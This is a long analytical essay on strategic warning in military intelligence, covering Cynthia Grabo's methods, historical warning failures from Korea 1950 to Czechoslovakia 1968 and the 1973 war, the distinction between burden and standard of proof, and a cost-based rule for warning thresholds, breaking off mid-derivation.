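# Burden of Proof and the Costs of Error in Strategic Warning

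## What a strategic warning is and how it can be wrong

Strategic warning is a judgment, possibly made weeks or months ahead, that an adversary is probably preparing a hostile act. The term comes from military intelligence, where the act was usually an invasion or a surprise attack and the judgment went to a president, minister or senior commander who still had time to respond. Analysts can fail to warn of an attack that comes, or warn of one that doesn't. How much evidence a warning should require, and who has to supply it, depends heavily on how much harm each mistake would do. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence now face a similar question when they decide how much evidence of danger they should require before holding back a model.

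Much of what outsiders know about strategic warning comes from Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst who specialised in it from 1949 to 1980. She wrote three classified volumes on the subject in the early 1970s and later condensed them for the public with an editor's help. Every major power tried to detect its enemies' preparations during the Second World War, but according to Grabo's *Warning Intelligence*, American analysts made warning a separate specialty only in the late 1940s, when the Berlin blockade and other Cold War threats led small groups to list the things a foreign state might do before going to war. The North Korean attack on South Korea in June 1950 caught Washington largely by surprise. Within weeks an interagency Watch Committee was meeting regularly to review the evidence, and it continued to do so for 25 years.

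Richard Betts is a political scientist whose work on surprise attack bears on why governments fail to act on warnings. His books include *Surprise Attack* (1982) and *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' profile *Richard K. Betts*, he is emeritus at Columbia University and a former staff member of the Senate's original intelligence committee. Columbia's school of international affairs (SIPA) also lists his service on advisory panels for several CIA directors.

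### A belief that nobody can check in time

In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) writes that a warning is a belief that "can be neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late". She therefore rejects the question people ask after a disaster, whether the government "had warning", which treats a warning as something a government either has or lacks. Before an attack, the analyst has some troop movements, reports of uneven quality and a theory about what they mean. The attack confirms the theory, but too late for it to be useful.

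A warning is a belief, so two officials can read the same file and come to believe different things. Grabo's reasons for this include knowledge of history, what the official had for breakfast, and confidence in the person giving the briefing. In the last week of August 1939, anyone who read the newspapers could judge that war was close. But virtually nobody who mattered expected the attack on Pearl Harbor, although Americans recognised Japan's military buildup and its aims in the Pacific almost as well as they did Hitler's aims in Europe.

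Tactical warning is notice that an attack is imminent or already under way. A radar operator who picks up approaching bombers gives tactical warning, which may leave a commander time to get aircraft off the ground but leaves no government time to mobilise or negotiate. A strategic warning can come months earlier and need not include a date. Grabo treats the probability of an attack and its imminence as separate matters, so an analyst may be confident that an army is preparing to invade without knowing whether it will move this week or in the spring. The line between strategic and tactical warning is blurred. Grabo asks whether a warning issued in the early afternoon of 20 August 1968, just before Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, would have been strategic or tactical, and leaves the question open. She also observes that where nobody has given strategic warning, commanders may ignore or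 misread the tactical warning when it arrives.

Analysts build strategic warnings out of indications. An indicator is a step they would expect an attacker to take, such as calling up reservists, and which they list in advance. An indication is evidence that the adversary is taking that step, such as a report that reservists in one district have received their papers. Almost anything can serve as an indication, including a photograph, a diplomatic note or the absence of something expected. When analysts doubt a report, they write "if true, this indicates". Grabo thought the word "indication" was well chosen because in ordinary English it means a sign, which is less than a certainty.

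Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, reviewed decades of writing, consulted working experts, and found "surprisingly little consensus" on how to define warning. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, reserves tactical warning for specific incidents (when, where and how an adversary will strike) and uses strategic warning for changes in the level or character of a threat that should make officials reconsider how ready they are. In 2017, the handbook of the Defense Warning Network, the Pentagon's formal warning system, instead distinguished the types by lead time, with strategic warning coming months to years ahead, tactical warning hours ahead or less, and "operational" warning in between. Proctor would phase out the strategic and tactical labels, partly because agencies can use them to claim a problem or to deny responsibility for it. That criticism of bureaucracies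 is fair, but Grabo's older distinction is still useful for deciding how much evidence is enough, because it separates cases in which the recipient has time to choose among responses from those in which hardly any choice is left.

### From report to order

On 3 October 1950, with the North Korean army in retreat, Chinese officials summoned the Indian ambassador in Beijing. They told him China would enter the war if American and other United Nations troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas. Grabo uses what followed as her main example of how warning works and fails.

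The ambassador's message was one indication, and the collector, the person or device that picks up information, was in this case a diplomat. Analysts then had to decide whether the message was a threat or a bluff, and they could compare it with other evidence as it arrived. Chinese forces were massing in Manchuria. From about 26 October, Chinese units were inside Korea, and American troops took prisoners from them. In early November, Chinese propaganda shifted to all-out support for the North. On 15 November, the interagency committee then responsible for judging enemy intentions reached a conclusion that Grabo counts as substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention, though it could have been clearer and more forceful.

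A warning then has to reach someone with the power to act. President Truman and General MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, had met on Wake Island a month earlier, and both had arrived with the assessment that China would probably stay out. Grabo says nobody can establish who read the November judgment or how many believed it. No order followed, and the troops kept advancing towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, without preparing defences. On 26 November the Chinese launched a massive offensive.

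This chain includes two decisions, each with its own threshold. The warning threshold is the probability at which an analyst or agency issues a warning, and the response threshold is the probability at which a decision-maker takes a given action. In November 1950 the committee judged the evidence strong enough to warn the government, but the commanders did not judge it strong enough to halt the army.

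The same gap appeared before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. For *When Will We Listen?*, Mitzel (1997) interviewed Charles Allen, who had been the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, the senior American official responsible for strategic warning. Allen concluded a week ahead that Iraq would invade. He relied mainly on images of Iraqi preparations and on the positions and numbers of the troops, which went well beyond what Iraq needed to seize Kuwait's share of the Rumaylah oil field. He could not persuade the Bush administration's national security team, who trusted Arab leaders' assurances that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. The account of those exchanges rests largely on Allen's memory six years later. But Mitzel also quotes the memoirs of James Baker, then Secretary of State, which support the main point that nobody at the top believed Saddam would attack.

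Policymakers can fall short of the response threshold because they accept the analyst's estimate but want more certainty before doing anything drastic, or because they do not believe the estimate. The two cases look alike from outside. The officials of 1990 seem not to have believed the estimate.

A decision-maker has a different response threshold for each action. Mobilisation is expensive, alarms the public and may provoke the attack it was meant to deter, so Grabo accepts that a policymaker may have compelling reasons to hold back after a warning. Less drastic steps can be justified by a lower probability of attack. She thinks a judgment in early December 1941 of even a 10% chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have been enough to disperse the fleet. A response threshold can therefore be below the warning threshold as well as above it, and policymakers have sometimes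 acted before the formal intelligence process reached the same judgment.

Readers can also misunderstand how likely an analyst thinks an event is. Some officials have tried to define "probable" as a range such as 60 to 90%, but Grabo cites studies in which even people who had discussed the same evidence at length attached quite different likelihoods to such terms. An analyst may write "probable" to mean 85%, and the reader may take it to mean 60%.

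### The four outcomes

Sorting cases by whether there was a warning and whether an attack followed gives four outcomes.

| | Attack follows | No attack follows |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit: Germany expected the Allied invasion of 1944 and prepared for it, though the time and place surprised its commanders | False alarm: early warnings of Germany's attack on Western Europe, which Hitler repeatedly postponed |
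| No warning | Miss: Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Correct silence: most days, between most states |

A miss is an attack for which there was no adequate warning or no adequate response. Korea in November 1950 counts as a miss even though there was a warning, because nobody acted on it. The term describes what happened to the government as a whole, without assigning blame. Grabo counts the response because soldiers caught in an offensive that their commander had ignored "are just as dead as if the warning had never been issued". Proctor sets a lower bar for analysts. He considers a warning successful, at a minimum, once it brings a decision-maker to a distinct decision point, whatever the official then decides, because intelligence officers are not supposed to push particular policies. His test is fairer to analysts, but a government needs Grabo's to know how often attacks will catch it unprepared.

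False alarms are hard to count because the term covers any warning or alert that no attack follows, whether or not the adversary had planned one. Some of the warnings that Hitler's postponements made false came from an informant inside German military intelligence, and they were correct on the day he gave them. In 1961 Britain judged that Iraq was about to invade Kuwait and sent troops first, and no invasion came. Mitzel treats this as a correct assessment and a prompt response. Anyone who counts only attacks would count it as a false alarm, and nobody can know whether Iraq would have invaded if Britain had not sent troops.

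The historical record is lopsided as a result. People remember the misses, but the best successes may be counted as false alarms because, as Grabo puts it, "A non-event attracts no attention". Davis concedes that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics keep a tally of strategic warnings that worked. The error rates therefore can't be taken directly from the record. Correct silence must be by far the most common outcome, since the base rate of attack (how often attacks happen in comparable periods, before anyone considers new evidence) is low. An analyst who never warned of anything would be right almost every day but would be useless.

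With the same evidence, an analyst can usually miss fewer threats only by raising more false alarms, and vice versa. Davis writes that analysts who are too cautious are blamed for failing to warn, while those who are too aggressive are accused of "crying wolf". False alarms also weaken belief in later warnings, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

### Burden of proof and standard of proof

Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof from the standard of proof, which arguments about warning tend to confuse. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and whose view prevails if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden, and the standard is proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If the jurors are unsure, the defendant goes free without having to prove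 anything. Most civil claims have a lower standard, as the law firm Ladas & Parry explains in its note *Evidentiary Standard to Invalidate a Patent*.

A patent case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2011 shows the difference between the burden of proof and the standard of proof. The software company i4i had sued Microsoft for infringement, and Microsoft replied that the patent was invalid because an earlier program, S4, already contained the invention. S4's source code no longer existed, so nobody could check. Since 1952, the burden of showing that a patent is invalid had rested on whoever attacks it, under the statute quoted in Jones Day's *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011). But Congress had not specified how strong the showing must be, as Morrissett points out in an article on the case, so Microsoft appealed over the standard. It argued that a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely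 than not, should have been enough, and did not claim that its evidence met the higher standard of "clear and convincing", according to Sunstein's *Clear and Convincing Evidence Is Still Required to Invalidate a Patent*. The Court disagreed and Microsoft lost. Under the lower standard, a jury with the same evidence and the same burden might have found for Microsoft.

Grabo compares strategic warning to a trial. Indications support a warning roughly as testimony supports a verdict, and a case that looks solid can fail because the defendant has a good reputation, has never done such a thing before, or has no obvious motive. But a jury judges something that has already happened, while an analyst judges a decision the adversary may not have made yet, which is one reason it makes little sense to demand proof.

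A warning judgment needs both a standard of proof and a decision about who bears the burden of proof. If a government announces only that it will reinforce a border once the probability of attack reaches 40%, it has set a standard. But when the reports conflict and its advisers cannot agree whether the figure is 20% or 50%, the rule does not settle whose view prevails. If the government instead announces only that analysts must make the case for an attack, the burden is clear, but the analysts have to guess whether "more likely than not" is enough or their superiors want near certainty.

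In July 1990 the burden of proof was on Allen. The default belief was that one Arab state would not attack another, and the officials who shared it did not have to explain why a bluff required the 100,000 troops that, according to Mitzel, were on the Kuwaiti border. If the burden had been on them, they would have had to explain this, even if the president's standard for acting had stayed the same.

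## Why warners are not asked to prove that an attack is coming

When war threatens, presidents and commanders want a yes-or-no answer from their intelligence services. Some press analysts to commit themselves. Others, Grabo writes, demand a degree of proof that is "absolutely unobtainable". She thinks they should accept a judgment of probability, usually on less evidence than they would like. Her arguments for this vary in strength, and analysts who don't need proof still need something to stop them from warning about everything.

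### A decision that nobody can prove in advance

An attack depends on what people decide, and people can change their minds up to the last moment. In the last week of August 1939, war was plainly coming, but no analyst could have proved it. An analyst could have said at most that war was highly probable or nearly certain.

Even a spy in the enemy's headquarters could not quite prove that an attack is coming. Grabo counts immediate access to the decision or order to attack as the only fully reliable indication, and even that information can go out of date. She cites figures on 162 military operations with a set starting date, of which about 44% began late, 5% early and 51% on time. A captured plan may also have been planted to mislead.

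The impossibility of proof rules out certainty as the standard for warning, but it doesn't show how far below certainty the standard should be. Jurors can't be certain either, yet courts still require proof beyond a reasonable doubt before they convict. An official could agree with everything Grabo writes about August 1939 and still insist on evidence as strong as Europe had that week. Such an official would hardly ever receive a warning, because evidence that strong has been rare in later crises.

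Grabo argues that analysts should still estimate an enemy's intentions, despite an old military precept that intelligence should estimate only what the enemy can do. She asks the reader to imagine the German high command in the spring of 1944 looking across the Channel at the Allied armies and declining to guess whether anyone planned to use them. States rarely pay for a huge military buildup without expecting to use it, so she considers the buildup itself often the best single piece of evidence of intent. Some smaller steps are even more telling, such as laying mines in sea approaches or assigning interpreters and interrogation teams to front-line units, because armed forces seldom take them in peacetime.

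Grabo's rule about buildups is hard to refute, however. When a state masses its forces and then doesn't attack, she can say that it would have attacked if it hadn't got what it wanted. She says this of the United States, which massed forces in 1962 over the Soviet missile bases in Cuba. That may well be true, and a government facing such a buildup would want to know it. But anyone who counts cases this way will seldom find one where the rule failed.

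### What waiting costs

A warning analyst has to judge before all the evidence is available, because the government needs time to respond. Scholars learn to check everything before they reach a conclusion, and Grabo thinks some well-trained people never unlearn the habit.

The 1973 war shows how little time there can be to act on clear evidence of an attack. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) writes that Israel assumed it would have 48 hours of clear warning before an Egyptian attack, enough to call up its reserves and move them to the border. Its senior commanders realised only on 5 October that the Egyptian manoeuvres near the Suez Canal were not another annual exercise. Israel ordered a partial call-up the next morning, but the war began that day, so the commanders could do little with the very good evidence they now had.

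Grabo adds that waiting often brings less new evidence than many officials expect, because they assume the signs will multiply as an attack approaches. In her experience, the visible work, such as moving divisions and stockpiling supplies, comes weeks or months ahead. Outsiders rarely detect the last steps, which are staff conferences, inspections, the issue of ammunition and the final orders. Analysts sometimes found that their warning "ran out" ten days or two weeks before an attack. A daily bulletin with nothing new to report may then lead readers to think the danger has eased.

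This is a stronger argument than the one that an attack can't be proved in advance, because it gives a reason to act on weaker evidence. But it depends on the response being slow. A commander who can put aircraft on alert in an hour loses less by waiting than a government that needs two days to mobilise. Grabo also draws mainly on crises that ended in an attack. In other crises, a few more days of watching may have turned up an innocent explanation, and nobody seems to have counted such cases.

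### The presumption of surprise

Grabo also tells analysts to presume that an adversary will try to surprise them, by hiding its preparations or lying about their purpose. In the early hours of 13 August 1961, East Germany closed the border between East and West Berlin almost in sight of Western patrols. Western intelligence collection was thought to be better there than anywhere else in the communist world. Analysts had studied the indications carefully, but these pointed to a milder step, closing access to Berlin from the rest of East Germany. Grabo often complains that people ignored the evidence, but she finds hardly any that they ignored in this case.

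Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise*, finds that surprise succeeded in every twentieth-century case in which an attacker attempted it. A Hoover Institution paper describes denial and deception as the easiest way to achieve surprise, and gives the example of Russia, which disguised its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as training exercises. American and British intelligence nevertheless warned their governments three months ahead, as Copple notes, so a disguise can fail. Gat's finding covers only attackers who sought surprise and leaves out suspicious troop movements that came to nothing, so it can't show how often such movements lead to an attack.

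The presumption of surprise mainly affects how much seeing nothing should reassure an analyst. Suppose an agency puts the chance of an attack at 10%, and an attacker would have to mobilise first. If the agency would detect nine mobilisations in ten, seeing none should lower its estimate to about 1%. If it would detect only three in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 7%. Grabo therefore wants analysts to separate things they know have not happened from things they could not have observed, and to avoid writing "we have no evidence that" when they had little chance of getting any. She says reports that a closed country looks normal are usually right, but largely because things are pretty normal about 95% of the time.

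Seeing nothing does not raise the estimate in either version of this example. An analyst who treats missing evidence as a sign of concealment has made a mistake, and the presumption of surprise makes that mistake tempting. Grabo does describe a worrying kind of quiet, when an army suddenly stops its routine training because its units are on alert. But an analyst who notices this has observed a change in the army's activity, which is different from having no information.

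### Keeping a report until someone can explain it

For single reports, Grabo reverses the usual burden of proof by placing it on whoever wants to discard the report. An analyst should keep an odd report until reasonably sure that it is false or has a "really satisfactory" innocent explanation, not just the most reassuring one available, because its meaning may become clear only when another report arrives weeks later.

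Her main tool is a chronology. The analyst records each odd event in a line or two under the date it happened rather than the date it was reported, marks doubtful items as doubtful, and includes moves by the analyst's own side that might have provoked a reaction. Nobody has to show at this stage that the events are connected. If the adversary made a secret decision in the spring, the chronology may show that its propaganda changed and its first call-up of reservists began in the same week, even though the reports arrived months apart. The analyst then asks whether each item fits preparation for war, continued peace, something in between, or nothing in particular.

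Critics objected that chronologies make unrelated events look connected merely because they happened at the same time. Grabo concedes that this can happen, but replies that after a crisis people nearly always judge more of the information to have been relevant than they did at the time. Because these reviews follow crises, they rarely cover the chronologies of quiet years, which also contain anomalies. Grabo writes that "while not all anomalies lead to crises, all crises are made up of anomalies", and a critic could emphasize the first half of that sentence as much as she emphasizes the second.

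Keeping a report takes very little effort, however, and Grabo does not reverse the burden of proof for issuing a warning. She says a good analyst will rarely if ever alert the government because of one report. An analyst who wants to warn still has to make a case from the whole file.

### The units that had not officially moved

Order-of-battle analysts keep the record of an enemy's military units, including their strength and locations. Before they "accept" that a unit exists or has moved, they want to know where it is and preferably its number. They would rather record a change late than have to retract it. In peacetime this caution does little harm. Grabo says that delays of two or three years in accepting a new unit were not unusual, and that some units stayed in the record under the wrong number for five or ten years.

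In a crisis the same caution could hold back a warning, as it did in several cases she describes.

| Event | What the indications analysts relied on | When the official estimate caught up |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese troops move to Manchuria, summer 1950 | Many reports of troops and trains heading north | About 1 October, after a delay of at least six weeks |
| Soviet troops from the Odessa district enter Hungary, autumn 1956 | Troop trains crossing Romania and a sudden travel ban there | About six months later, when a unit number turned up |
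| North Vietnam mobilises, 1965 | Hanoi's public calls for recruits | About a year later |

In August 1950, indications analysts wanted to report that "major elements" of the Fourth Field Army, one of China's largest formations, could be in Manchuria. The order-of-battle analysts, who reviewed the warning reports, vetoed the phrase. Grabo asks whether an earlier admission would have left American troops better prepared for China's November offensive, but doesn't claim to know.

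The two groups reasoned differently from the same reports. An order-of-battle analyst who could identify two units on the move recorded two, while an indications analyst treated the two as a sample and supposed that others were probably moving as well. In Grabo's cases the second method came closer to the truth, but even it could underestimate the number of units. Poland normally had two Soviet divisions. In early August 1968 it turned out to have 11 or 12, which Grabo says hardly any indications analyst would have believed at the time.

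Order-of-battle analysts had a defensible reason for their rule, since an unidentified unit may be one already in the record that has moved, and counting it again would exaggerate the threat. In all of Grabo's examples, the troops were really there. A fair test would also include cases in which analysts inferred forces that did not exist, such as one she mentions from the late 1950s, when American intelligence greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. She says this caused no real harm, and that some might even think it was good for the defence budget. Lin (2012), in the law journal *I/S*, writes that the United States, lacking good information about enemy missiles, built up its forces beyond what the threat warranted. Lin's judgment seems better, because spending money and building weapons against an imaginary threat is a cost of error even if nobody dies.

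Grabo would keep the stricter method, but she proposes that in a crisis a supervisor should hear both sides, and that order-of-battle analysts should lose their veto over what senior officials may read. An official who learns that a large but unidentified force seems to be moving can still decide to wait until analysts identify it.

### What is supposed to stop unfounded alarms

Grabo knew that colleagues thought warning analysts cried wolf to justify their salaries. She calls the warning analyst a devil's advocate and says that others sometimes describe the method as assuming "the worst case". But she denies that a competent analyst takes the worst view of every rumour. Lin writes that many analysts feel obliged to present the worst case so that policymakers know the outer limits of the possible harm, although the worst case is rarely the most likely one. A worst case helps planners decide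 what to guard against, but it misleads readers who take it for a forecast.

Her first safeguard is exhaustive research. She tells everyone in warning work to beware above all of the person who judges an enemy's likely action without the most detailed review of the evidence. Analysts who knew their files well sometimes calmed an alarm that a few unconfirmed reports had started. This safeguard is hard to reconcile with her argument that there is no time to wait, and she admits that in a crisis analysts may receive ten times the usual number of items needing attention. She answers that they must do most of the research beforehand, by keeping chronologies and studying how the adversary mobilised in earlier crises.

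The second safeguard is to state how probable the attack is. An official who reads "one chance in five" knows that the analyst has not promised an attack. In her earlier pamphlet, Grabo also describes warning as a series of judgments that normally become firmer as indications accumulate, so an analyst can begin with a weak warning and revise it. But stating a probability disciplines analysts only if somebody later checks whether attacks followed about a fifth of the "one in five" warnings, and Davis concedes that the CIA kept no such tally.

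She also offers five questions for weighing the evidence as a whole:

- Is the adversary's leadership committed to the objective?
- Could military force achieve it, at least in part?
- Does the adversary have the necessary forces, or will it soon?
- Have the other options run out?
- Is the risk low, or at least tolerable?

Five firm yeses to Grabo's questions mean that the chance of attack is high, and each no lowers it. For the Soviet Union's border dispute with China in 1969, Grabo can give a firm yes only to the first question, and the Soviet Union did not launch a major war. Her method can therefore lead an analyst to judge an attack unlikely, but that judgment can be wrong. Before October 1973, Israelis would have answered no to the questions about Egypt's forces and the risk. They were largely right that Egypt could not defeat them, but President Sadat had calculated that even an unsuccessful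 attack would bring the political result he wanted.

These safeguards would stop a careless alarm but are less useful against a careful analyst who is too ready to warn, because Grabo relies on that analyst being "responsible" and "experienced" and gives no way to tell who is. The safeguards also do not set the probability at which a warning should go out, so two analysts who both put the chance of attack at 20% could follow all her advice and still disagree about whether to warn.

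### Plans that depend on certainty

Copple, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, applies the argument to military planning. American planners distinguish "ambiguous" warning, when an enemy's preparations are visible but their purpose is in doubt, from "unambiguous" warning in the last days before a war. Copple once watched a group of officers spend more than 90 minutes trying to define unambiguous warning for a war plan without getting any closer to agreement. A plan that begins on unambiguous warning may therefore have no agreed starting point, and Copple wants plans to begin on ambiguous warning, based on how ready the adversary is to fight.

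The 1973 war supports this recommendation. Egypt had held a yearly exercise near the canal since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts came to expect troops there each autumn. About a week before the attack, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the exercise, and then publicly announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Copple points out that Egypt only had to create enough doubt to delay the Israeli call-up, not hide everything. If an attacker knows that its victim insists on certainty, one reassuring signal may be enough to keep the victim waiting.

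But Israel's overly high standard of proof was only part of the problem. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, was also looking for evidence in the wrong place, and a lower standard would not have changed that. He was watching Egyptian airfields because he expected a war to begin with bombing. Israeli intelligence also held that Egypt would not fight without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles. Egypt had planned a ground crossing instead.

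The same is true of Copple's other main case, Pearl Harbor. The US Navy issued a war warning on 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack, but its analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to strike Malaya. Copple says the commanders in Hawaii waited for information to resolve the ambiguity. But they had also misjudged where the attack would fall, and a lower standard of proof does not correct that by itself. Copple's remark that there have been dozens of failures for every success like Ukraine is also a guess, since nobody has a full list of the successes.

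The rarity of war is another reason to ask for less certainty. According to Gat, scholars including Betts and Ephraim Kam, author of *Surprise Attack* (1988), explain successful surprise partly by how rare wars are compared with long periods of calm. The Israeli army's study *Early Warning Revisited* (2025) takes from Kam the idea that surprise involves a gap between what the victim expected and what happened. After years of peace, people expect more peace, and they are usually right.

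The rarity of war makes a high standard of proof difficult to meet. Suppose the base rate of attack is 1% a month. To raise the chance of an attack this month to 10%, the evidence has to be 11 times likelier if an attack is coming than if none is. To reach 50% it has to be 99 times likelier, and to reach 95% nearly 1,900 times. Troop movements that might be an exercise seldom provide such strong evidence, especially if the adversary has arranged for them to look like one. An official who insists on 95% will therefore miss most attacks that begin under cover of an exercise. But if analysts warn whenever the chance reaches 10%, and their estimates are accurate, as many as nine warnings in ten will be false alarms.

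### Why analysts still wait for proof

For decades, American doctrine has not required analysts to prove that an attack is coming, but many still behave as though they must. A declassified CIA paper on anticipating sudden change lists some of the reasons: fear of crying wolf, being wrong, upsetting the group's consensus, and annoying superiors. Grabo saw the same fears and found them strongest when the evidence was of a new kind and would be bad news for policymakers. In the mid-1950s, an intelligent supervisor of Soviet political analysis resisted for weeks the judgment that Moscow was about to export arms to the Middle East. He argued that the Soviet Union never would because it had never sold arms outside the communist world.

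Fear of being wrong also affects how analysts write. Grabo criticizes a statement she often read, that a deployment "significantly increases the enemy's capability to attack, if he should decide to do so". Its author will be right whatever happens. But readers may conclude that the enemy has not decided anything yet, and that the intelligence service will report the decision when it comes. Grabo thinks large deployments usually follow from a decision of some kind, so the last clause can falsely reassure readers.

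Fear of blame doesn't push analysts toward warning, even though inquiries after a disaster nearly always ask why nobody gave warning, and hardly anyone investigates a false alarm. This is probably because the two errors bring blame on different people. Grabo says that when a warning fails, the majority in every agency has usually been wrong together, so an analyst who kept quiet shares the blame with many others. An analyst who warned alone, and saw no attack follow, has to face the same supervisor the next morning. Attacks are much rarer than false alarms, so most analysts will be blamed for a false alarm far more often than for a missed attack. A wrong prediction can therefore hurt an analyst more than silence, even though a missed attack is much worse for the country.

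Some analysts keep quiet because they think a warning would make no difference. By 1949 Washington had decided that South Korea was not essential to its military position in the Far East, and it had no plan to defend the country, so analysts who expected North Korea to attack saw no urgency in saying so. In March 1950 Army intelligence correctly reported that the North could attack at any time, but added that it didn't believe the North would, at least for the time being. Grabo calls the report that the North could attack a warning in itself, and thinks the added prediction cancelled it.

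Analysts are not always timid. Before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, numerous junior analysts and border sentries raised the alarm, according to a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). Copple reports that officials in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had seen Hamas's attack plan 14 months earlier and dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". In many of Grabo's cases, too, analysts argued for a warning and their superiors or colleagues overruled them. Gat doubts that personal bias or groupthink can explain failures of warning at all, since surprise succeeded everywhere and such faults can't account for differences between cases. His objection is weaker than it looks, because a cause present in every case wouldn't produce differences between them either. But it is still a good reason not to expect braver analysts to be enough to prevent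 surprise.

### Czechoslovakia, 1968

Grabo returns most often to the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, which she followed as a senior researcher for the Watch Committee. Her account is one insider's testimony, based partly on a study she wrote after the invasion, and she belonged to the staff whose methods the outcome seemed to vindicate.

That year the Czechoslovak leader, Alexander Dubcek, was pursuing reforms that Moscow feared would end communist control. On 7 and 8 May the Soviet Union mobilised some of the units that would later invade and moved them to the border, where they waited for more than three months. American intelligence did not detect the call-up of the reservists who filled out these units. In June more Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia for what Moscow called an exercise.

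By mid-July, Grabo says, American analysts agreed that the crisis was grave but disagreed about how it would end. One group thought an invasion would be irrational because it would do so much damage to Moscow's relations with the United States and with Western communist parties, so it tended to see each military move as further pressure on Dubcek. The other group thought Soviet leaders could not tolerate losing Czechoslovakia and would use force if nothing else worked. The two groups interpreted the same troop movements differently because they started from different views of what Soviet leaders wanted most.

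A much larger mobilisation began in the second half of July, under cover of a "rear services exercise" for supply troops. The Soviet army took trucks and drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest. In the last days of July, travellers in Poland reported heavy Soviet troop movements at several border crossings. It was the largest buildup of Soviet combat power since the Second World War, bigger than the force that had crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956. The supplies were perhaps the most persuasive evidence for the analysts who expected an invasion. Moscow might have moved divisions merely to frighten Dubcek, but these analysts could see no use for so much transport and support except an invasion.

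Around 1 August, American intelligence concluded that Soviet forces were highly prepared to invade. Moscow then reached a shaky political agreement with the Czechoslovaks, and the analysts relaxed. Their reports put less stress on the Soviet ability to invade, although it was still growing. The intelligence agencies had described that ability clearly but put off judging whether Moscow would use it. They seem to have expected more specific evidence if an invasion was close. None came in time, and the troops crossed the border shortly before midnight on 20 August.

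Grabo's main charge is that the agencies relied too much on the hope of a last-minute tactical warning and too little on the excellent strategic evidence they already had. She adds that some important reports apparently never reached senior intelligence officials because there was too much material to pass on. Her account is detailed and fits her other cases, but it gives the sceptics' arguments only in her summary, after events had proved them wrong. A threat meant to frighten Dubcek would also have needed real troops and supplies to be convincing. Grabo answers that the force was far larger than a threat required, which is plausible but is still her own estimate.

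She also allows that the Soviet leadership may not have made its final decision until 16 or 17 August. If so, the analysts who saw only pressure in July may have been right at the time. The agencies' judgment in August is harder to defend, because they took the political agreement as a reason to worry less while the army that could invade was still at the border.

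## How the costs of the two errors set the threshold

When analysts agree on the probability of an attack but not on whether to warn, they disagree about how much harm a false alarm and a missed attack would each do. More evidence about the enemy won't resolve that disagreement. Even rough estimates of the two harms are enough to calculate the threshold for warning.

### The rule

Suppose a commander can order an alert or do nothing. If an attack comes, the alert saves an amount B compared with doing nothing. If no attack comes, the alert wastes an amount C. Both have to be in the same unit, whether that is money, lives or some agreed mixture. When the probability of attack is p, the commander can expect to gain pB and to lose (1 − p)C. The alert is worth ordering if the gain is larger, which is the case when

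p > C/(B + C)

If the alert would save four times as much as it might waste, the threshold is 20%, and if it would save 19 times as much, the threshold is 5%. A commander who thinks the two errors are equally bad should act once an attack is more likely than not, which is also the standard of proof in a civil case. The criminal standard is higher because most people think it is far worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

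B is awkward to estimate directly, so it helps to split it up. Let A be the cost of the alert, which the government pays whether or not an attack comes. Let L be the loss from an unopposed attack, and e the share of that loss the alert prevents. If an attack comes, the alert saves eL but still costs A, so B is eL − A. If no attack comes, the government has wasted A, so C is A. B + C is then simply eL, and the rule becomes

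p > A/(eL)

People arguing about a warning tend to talk about L, the loss from an attack, and forget e, the fraction of that loss an alert would prevent. Suppose an alert that would prevent the whole loss is worth ordering at a 2% chance of attack. If it would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the chance must be 20%. If eL is smaller than A, the cost of the alert, even a certain attack doesn't justify it. Grabo concedes that no amount of warning would have changed the military outcome in Czechoslovakia in 1968, so for anyone thinking of defending the country, e was close to zero, however good the evidence.

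The value of e also shrinks as an attack gets closer. Israel's call-up on the morning of 6 October 1973 could prevent much less than the same order could have two days earlier. Waiting may bring better evidence, but it also raises the threshold the evidence has to meet.

### A 10% chance at Pearl Harbor

Grabo guesses that even a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led Washington to disperse the fleet. The rule shows when that would have been the right decision. At a 10% chance, dispersal makes sense if C is no more than a tenth of B + C, so B must be at least nine times C. This means dispersal must cost no more than a tenth of the loss it would prevent.

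Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, examined the American records of 1941 and found that officers worried about the training the fleet would lose if it went to sea. Two senior commanders in Hawaii also wrote that a successful raid might rule out effective American offensives in the western Pacific "for a long period". But nobody in these documents compared the loss of training with the harm a raid could do.

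The least certain quantity is e. Ships at sea are harder to find than ships at anchor, but a ship sunk in the ocean can't be recovered, while one sunk in a shallow harbour can sometimes be raised. A planner who thought dispersal would prevent only a fifth of the loss could accept a cost of at most a fiftieth of L.

The 10% also has to refer to a stated period, or officials might compare a month's danger with the cost of a day's fuel. If it meant the coming weekend, the navy had to weigh it against the cost of a weekend at sea. If it meant the coming month, with the danger spread evenly, the chance on any single day was only about a third of 1%, and the fleet would have had to stay out all month to avoid the full 10%.

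### How strong the evidence has to be

The rule gives the probability at which to act, but analysts also need to know how strong a set of reports must be to reach that probability. Signal detection theory, a method for choosing a cut-off when the evidence is noisy, deals with this problem. People use it in fields such as medical diagnosis, weather forecasting, credit scoring and fraud detection.

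The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier the evidence is if an attack is coming than if none is. Multiplying the odds of attack before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. If p0 is the base rate, an alert is worth ordering when the likelihood ratio is greater than

((1 − p0)/p0) × (C/B)

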